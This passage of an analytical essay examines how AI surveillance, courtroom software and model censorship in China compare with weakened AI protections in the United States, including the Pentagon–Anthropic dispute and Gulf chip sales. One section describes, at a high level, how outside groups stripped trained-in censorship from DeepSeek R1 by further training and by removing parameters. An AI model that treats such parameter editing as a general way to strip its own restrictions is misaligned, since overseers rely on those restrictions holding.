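Police AI therefore cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by about half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference either, which suggests that the effect does not just reflect better-run places. But the one-quarter figure is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

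Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of their new recruits had desk jobs. This modestly supports Amodei's fear that dictators will need fewer people to carry out their orders, though the police still needed officers to act on what the software found.

Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for private customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so political control at home helped build an export industry. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

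Police in Xinjiang did enormous harm with much cruder software. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a platform that combined police records into a file on each resident and flagged people as suspicious. Officials often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard or being Uyghur. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people, and police detained most of them. Cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free. Superiors still told officers that "computers cannot lie".

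The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses the technology against crime and terrorism and does not target any ethnic group. But the platform did not need to be accurate to send people to the camps, because nobody could challenge it. Better AI might make fewer mistakes, but it would also let the police watch more people for less money.

### Courts, prisons and minority languages

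Newer AI tools reach further into the justice system. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traced them through Chinese contracts, official announcements and news reports. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the research. The study acknowledges that some claims about what the tools can do may be marketing, because officials and sellers both have reasons to exaggerate.

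The best-documented example is the "206 System" in Shanghai's courts, which the Chinese company iFlyTek built. It brings together evidence from police, prosecutors and courts, and advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous they are. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 factors, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the final recommendation but did not disclose the data, the model or its accuracy. A separate Shanghai model recommends sentences, and prosecutors who want to depart from its recommendation must explain why and fill in an approval form.

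A defendant who cannot examine the software's score against them has lost part of the right to a fair trial. But Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so most defendants had little chance of acquittal before courts adopted the software. The software probably does more to speed up convictions than to make them more likely. The Supreme People's Court has said that AI will only assist judges, though it also ordered every court to have an AI system by 2025.

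A prison in Guangzhou uses facial recognition at roll call to flag inmates who look angry and call a psychologist. A prisoner could therefore attract attention for a facial expression alone.

Companies have little reason to build good models for Uyghur or Tibetan, which have few speakers with money to spend, so the state is paying for them. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory also aims to build a platform for monitoring and controlling public opinion. It says the same work applies to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many Uyghurs live in Central Asia and Turkey, and Mongolian is the language of neighbouring Mongolia. These are plans, and there is no evidence that the laboratory is already monitoring people abroad.

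### Who buys surveillance AI

The best evidence on exports is the count of deals in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They started with a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance and searched company websites and news reports for more sales. The 2025 version lists 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

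The types of government that bought from each differed more than the totals did. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the world's 100 largest economies. Weak democracies are countries that hold elections but score poorly on a standard index of democracy.

| Seller | Average mature democracy | Average autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
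| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Autocracies and weak democracies bought nearly three times as many systems from China as from the United States. But they bought about two thirds of their systems from neither country, and mature democracies, which are richer, bought more than twice as many overall.

Because some countries trade more with China in general, the economists compared its sales of surveillance AI with those of other advanced products, such as those used in robotics and genetics. China sold the other products about equally to autocracies or weak democracies and to stronger democracies. But it was 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to a country if that country was an autocracy or weak democracy. American companies showed no such difference.

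In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal to buy Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. The link is barely statistically significant, but it did not appear in mature democracies, or for purchases of American surveillance AI or China's other advanced products. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that governments under pressure were buying several tools of control at once.

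Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections fall further. Among autocracies and weak democracies, one of the 21 that bought the most at those times became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. These numbers are small, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. They think governments that are tightening control tend both to buy the technology and to weaken elections. Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that result is less certain.

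### From deals to repression

A deal shows that someone bought a system, not how they used it. The same camera network can find stolen cars or protesters. The count includes security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and an Israeli product that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. The economists also know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a small pilot can count as much as a national network.

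The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Direct reporting on how the technology is used is much stronger evidence than a sales record, but it covers only a few countries.

If governments buy because they face unrest, buyers' demand drives much of the spread. If China refused to sell to a ruler, he or she could try one of the other 35 exporting countries in the data. China still contributes, because its companies developed their products for police who wanted to prevent protests. They may also sell more cheaply, and Beijing may subsidise sales to friendly governments, though the data cannot show whether it does. American companies have also partly withdrawn, with IBM, Microsoft and Google each adopting some limit on sales to police or governments, beginning in 2018. China's exports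 already tilted towards autocracies before then, but to a lesser degree.

The records also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and before the Chinese open-weight models that many countries now use. They cover facial recognition and city management systems, not systems that read a population's messages. If language models make that kind of surveillance cheap, a government could do it with a model it downloads for free, which would not appear in sales records.

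### American suppliers to Chinese police

American companies sold China much of the technology its police used to build their surveillance. According to Kang, IBM worked with the Chinese defence contractor Huadi in 2009 on the "Golden Shield", the main police information system. The blueprints included the aim to "consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM also licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell Chinese police IBM's i2 software, which finds connections between suspects. Landasoft later copied i2 to build the platform that flagged people in Xinjiang, according to leaked emails.

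Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until American sanctions stopped them. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese company advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition". German, Japanese and South Korean companies also supplied the Chinese police, but American companies were by far the largest suppliers.

IBM told the Associated Press that these were "old, stale interactions" and that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Nvidia said it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police. Several other companies said they obeyed export laws, and lawyers told the reporters that many sales fell into a legal grey area. American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the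 foreign equipment. But purchasing records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese police systems.

This history weakens the idea that American technology carries American values with it. While the law allowed it, American companies sold technology to Chinese police, sometimes using the Communist Party's own slogans in their marketing. Sanctions and bad publicity restrained them more than the American political system did. Withdrawing late also had limited effect, since Chinese police kept IBM's method through Landasoft's copy after IBM had left.

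### The censorship rules

China's open-weight models reach far more foreigners than its police cameras do, and their developers work under the censorship rules. The government checks public chatbots for "core socialist values" before their release. A national standard from 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, converts the rules into numbers, which Ryan and colleagues set out:

| What the developer checks | Threshold |
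|---|---|
| "Illegal or undesirable" material in a source of training data | No more than 5% |
| Training items that staff sample by hand | At least 4,000, of which 96% must pass |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk |
| Acceptable answers in a random test of 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model ought to refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model ought to answer | It refuses fewer than 5% |

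Some of the 31 risks, such as racism, leaks of personal data and incitement to terrorism, would worry any government. But a companion set of test questions, which Fudan University and a state standards institute released in 2024, classifies a request for help planning a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

The limit on refusals prevents a developer from complying with a model that avoids all talk of history or culture. The model has to give an acceptable answer, so the developer has a reason to teach it the official account. Users may find it harder to notice what an answer leaves out than to notice a refusal.

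### Censorship in models used abroad

The Australian institute's researchers tested this with 200 images: 160 of sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and 40 controls. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its meaning in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

The results depended heavily on who was running the model. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the sensitive prompts on Alibaba's own international service. When an American company hosted Qwen, it answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. So Alibaba's service was filtering many prompts, but some of the censorship was built into the model and remained when another company ran it. Z.ai's GLM refused many of the images on its developer's service but almost none on an American one.

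Some models answered but repeated the party's position. When Baidu's Ernie was shown a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the religious movement if prompted in English, but warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults" if prompted in simplified Chinese. ChatGPT was also more guarded than Google's Gemini, so Chinese models are not the only ones that are cautious about politics.

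In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. China's internet censors have long worked in a similar way, leaving some criticism online but removing posts that could bring a crowd together. The experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or a company's own caution produced the pattern.

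If the same pattern holds in everyday use, a Chinese model would be more willing to help someone in Kampala plan a march against Uganda's government than someone in Chengdu plan one against China's. It would then protect Beijing from criticism abroad but do little for foreign rulers who might want to use it. But on Alibaba's own service, Qwen ignored about 15% of the prompts in a control group that was mostly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

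The language of the question also matters. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in which the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Canada would therefore see more of the party's line than their neighbours. CAISI had also found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI is not a neutral judge, but the other tests had similar results.

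The bias can extend beyond Chinese politics. The newsletter underreportedchina describes an Estonian analysis in which DeepSeek was vague about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and added, unprompted, that China had always supported peace (*How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*).

Yet models vary a great deal. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, on 10,030 prompts that the company's R1 model censored. V3 censored only about 13% of them. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily nineteen models from Chinese and Western developers help with political claims. Ten of them treated claims critical of China much like any other political topic.

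### Whether users can remove it

Downloading a model removes part of its censorship. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite an answer, and those filters do not come with the published parameters. The remaining censorship is in the parameters, which developers can change. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have done this to R1 in two ways. Some trained it further on factual answers to the questions it had avoided. Others found the parameters most closely tied to censorship and altered or removed them. The paper reports that the altered models refused far less and kept most of their ability.

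Sometimes the censorship disappears without anyone trying to remove it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from the first, responded that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

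A skilled team can therefore remove much of the censorship, and a newspaper or university that relies on a Chinese model has good reason to. Most businesses will not bother, because tasks such as sorting a bank's invoices with Qwen do not involve censored topics like Tiananmen. The people most exposed are students and ordinary readers who use a chatbot without knowing that it is built on a Chinese model. The chatbot's developer would have to test for omissions in every language its customers speak, since a model that answers freely in English may not do so in Chinese.

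Foreign governments can also retrain open models, an option that police cameras do not give them. They can remove Beijing's restrictions or add their own, and an American open-weight model would work just as well as a Chinese one for adding them.

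## Whether the race weakens rights in the United States and among its partners

Supporters of American leadership want a democracy to win the AI contest because they expect it to respect people's rights more than the Chinese Communist Party would. Some critics argue that competing with China is making the United States less free, because officials can cite the race to justify removing protections or expanding surveillance. Washington has weakened some protections since January 2025. It is much harder to show that competition with China was the reason, because Trump had promised voters less regulation and more deportations and might have done the same things even if China had no AI industry.

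### The theory of mutual deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to get ahead of a rival and write new ones once it has won. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks that if both countries do this, both end up with dangerous technology and nothing to restrain it.

He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies down, and the lead helps national security more than the lack of rules harms it. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Such percentage gaps are misleading, but Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average also suggests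 that any lead is short.

Abiri writes that companies report working faster under clear rules, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. This research is weaker evidence about AI, because a carmaker can plan for an emissions limit years ahead, while an AI developer may release several models in a year. Abiri also expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier after that, and eventually to leave people unable to control AGI.

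Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. China's 2023 rules for chatbots dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and Reuters judged the final rules far less onerous. But developers still had to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. If competition influenced those rules, it removed a burden on companies without removing the censorship.

Abiri has good evidence that politicians and companies use the race as an argument. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting "European-style regulations". But a senator who already disliked regulation would have welcomed the argument, so the quotation doesn't show that competition with China changed his mind.

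### Biden's order and its replacement

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Under that order, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test any AI that could affect people's rights, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

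Three days later he signed a second order, which told agencies to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of "global AI dominance". The text, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), never names China. It also criticizes "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". Domestic politics explains most of the repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised it on similar grounds, accusing Biden of holding back innovation and imposing left-wing ideas.

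The repeal removed only some protections for people's rights. The budget office's replacement rules of April 2025 still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI, keep people in charge of it and let those affected appeal, but dropped the specific duty to look for discrimination. Neither the old rules nor the new ones covered national security systems.

### The order against state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of the binding American rules come from the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump tried to achieve something similar to the ban by executive order.

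This time he cited the race directly. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He also complained that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some laws force companies to build bias into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered software used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

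A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to withhold part of their federal broadband money if their AI laws were "onerous". He promised that the national law he wanted would still let states protect children and set rules for their own use of AI.

The threat to funding affected bills that had not yet passed. Missouri stood to lose $900 million of its $1.7 billion in funding, and some lawmakers there hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm done by AI. In Louisiana, legislators abandoned or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, before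 any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

Elsewhere the order has had less effect. By June states were increasingly regulating AI despite it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Connecticut had adopted a broad law over the industry's objections. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Justice Department has since folded its task force into a larger one on "super intelligence". Congress may settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would limit what states can require of the largest developers. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's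 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors now wants to let states keep stronger protections.

Rights groups object mainly that the state laws would give way to a lack of regulation. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) predicts a "regulatory vacuum" and points to people who have already been mistakenly imprisoned or fired partly because of AI systems. It also warns that withholding broadband money could leave some Americans without affordable internet access. Human Rights Watch considers the talk of global dominance a pretext and the order another step in the administration's erosion of rights.

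The race with China does not explain the Colorado example well. Checking whether an employer's software rejects older applicants does not slow the training of a frontier model, and Trump's stated objection to the Colorado law was about bias. The administration could still reasonably argue that China competes by putting AI to use, so rules that discourage American employers from adopting it matter too.

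### A safety order delayed

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on the security of advanced models, hours before company heads were due at the White House. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*). This is the clearest case of a president citing China as his reason for holding back a safeguard.

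Trump signed a revised AI safety order on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before its release, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Participation is voluntary for companies.

If every American company had accepted the longer review, new models would have reached the public about three months later, a delay equal to 43% of the seven-month average gap with China (3 ÷ 7). A 30-day review would delay them by at most about 14% of the gap. The delay would not grow with each new model, however, and companies could keep using a model and building its successor while officials tested it, so the American lead would shrink by much less than these percentages.

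China was one of several reasons for the delay in signing the AI executive order. Freifeld and colleagues report that the industry feared for its profits, and TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order* reports that companies wanted a shorter review. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent favoured safeguards, while David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, opposed them. Some officials also disliked anything that resembled Biden's policy.

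Government review of AI models can threaten rights too. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that vague criteria for choosing models to review could let officials target companies in conflict with the administration, according to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Whatever its motives, the administration was willing to restrict a leading American company when it saw a security risk.

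### Immigration and surveillance

AI affects individuals most directly when the government itself uses it, and officials seldom mention China when discussing these uses. In April 2025 the immigration agency ICE agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to help choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. The news site 404 Media reported that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of American citizens.

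In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. That September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian views.

Officials justified these programmes by citing illegal immigration, terrorism and antisemitism. Trump had campaigned on mass deportation, and the programmes don't depend on a rival having good AI, so they would probably exist without the race.

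Competition with China may weaken rights in the United States indirectly, by discouraging Congress from adopting protections. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that requiring people's consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors", according to the AI Now Institute. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, which leaves government agencies more personal data to buy and combine. Business groups cited China when they opposed a 2022 privacy bill, but the bill also failed because Californian politicians did not want a weaker federal law to override their state's.

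### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 and that September demanded that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in court papers that it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

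American law permits a good deal of mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry. Government agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, so using software to piece together millions of people's movements and opinions might be legal. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

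In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the main law to deal with hostile foreign actors.

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech. She wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

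The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under that law. The judges wrote that because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would alter the model to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's open and honest restrictions are not the kind of risk the law covers.

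On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

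The race is part of the background to this dispute. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, and ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its contracts. But a defence ministry with no rival in AI might also refuse to let a supplier decide how its software may be used, and Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests a domestic dispute. Some former security officials use the race to defend Anthropic. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, who once ran the CIA, and others told the court that the company's position strengthens America's edge in AI.

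### Chips for the Gulf

Competition with China more clearly influences American deals with Gulf monarchies, because Washington wants them to build on American technology instead of Huawei's. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The much larger Qatari deal a year later also included monitoring, but its announcement included no human rights conditions. Such monitoring can keep chips away from China without protecting Qatari journalists from the police.

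New American AI chips could help governments that already punish online speech monitor more people. The Emirates arrested the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in 2017 and sentenced him to ten years in prison over social media posts. In 2016, someone had tried to infect his phone with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. With enough computing power, a security service could use language models to read everyone's messages instead of choosing whose phone to hack. There is no public evidence that Gulf governments have used the chips this way.

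Rights conditions would not be hard to add. American officials already plan to check who uses the chips in Qatar, so they could also bar police and intelligence agencies from using them to monitor critics. If Washington asked too much, a Gulf state could threaten to buy Huawei chips, which would come without such conditions. But Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, which weakens that threat.

The race explains why Washington is eager to sell, but it only partly explains why the sales lack rights conditions. American governments sold weapons to the same Gulf monarchies for decades without insisting on political freedom, and American AI companies also want Gulf money. In a leaked 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment even though it might enrich dictators, because staying at the frontier without that capital would be much harder.

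### Whether a free country can correct itself

Defenders of American leadership can point out that Americans can fight back. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its cases. Journalists revealed how ICE uses facial recognition. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove the officials who surveil them.

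These remedies are slow and do not reach everyone. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one of Anthropic's two designations about three weeks after Hegseth issued it, but she did not rule against it in full until August. The other designation still stands, and the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems. Foreign students cannot vote. People also have trouble suing over secret surveillance because they must usually show that it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by Amnesty International and others for that reason.

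Another reply is that regulation has costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's growth assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes the more concrete complaint that rules conflict. Some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

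The strongest reply is that a Chinese lead would be worse for human rights than anything Washington has done. Even if that is true, it justifies only measures that help America keep its lead. Faster testing of new models might help, but scanning immigrants' faces does not, and neither does leaving rights conditions out of a chip sale that would probably have gone ahead even with those conditions.

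### Telling the race from domestic politics

Competition with China does not seem to be the main cause of weaker protections, because governments facing the same competition have not weakened the same protections. Biden restricted chip sales to China and ordered safety reporting at home within about a year of each other. His 2021 order on competition also rejected the claim that America needs giant companies to match foreign ones, saying that the remedy for foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of domestic ones. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Florida's Republican government has sued OpenAI, although Trump favours light regulation because of China. Nearly half of the state attorneys general cited national security as a reason to regulate AI immediately, according to *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State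 Laws* (Steele, 2026).

An administration that dropped safeguards only to stay ahead should become more willing to restore them as its lead grew. In September Trump thought the United States was at least a year ahead, yet he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's position. Trump may fear losing the lead, but his refusal to change course is at least as consistent with a general dislike of regulation.

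Private records would be better evidence than speeches, because emails or drafts might show that officials gave up a safeguard they wanted after a warning about China. The new committees will have the power to subpoena these records. The change of control in Congress also provides a test. From January, Democrats will write bills while facing the same Chinese companies and much the same gap between American and Chinese models. If they also weaken protections and cite China, the race will look like a cause in its own right. If they instead pass a law that lets states keep stronger rules, party control will seem to matter more than competition with China.
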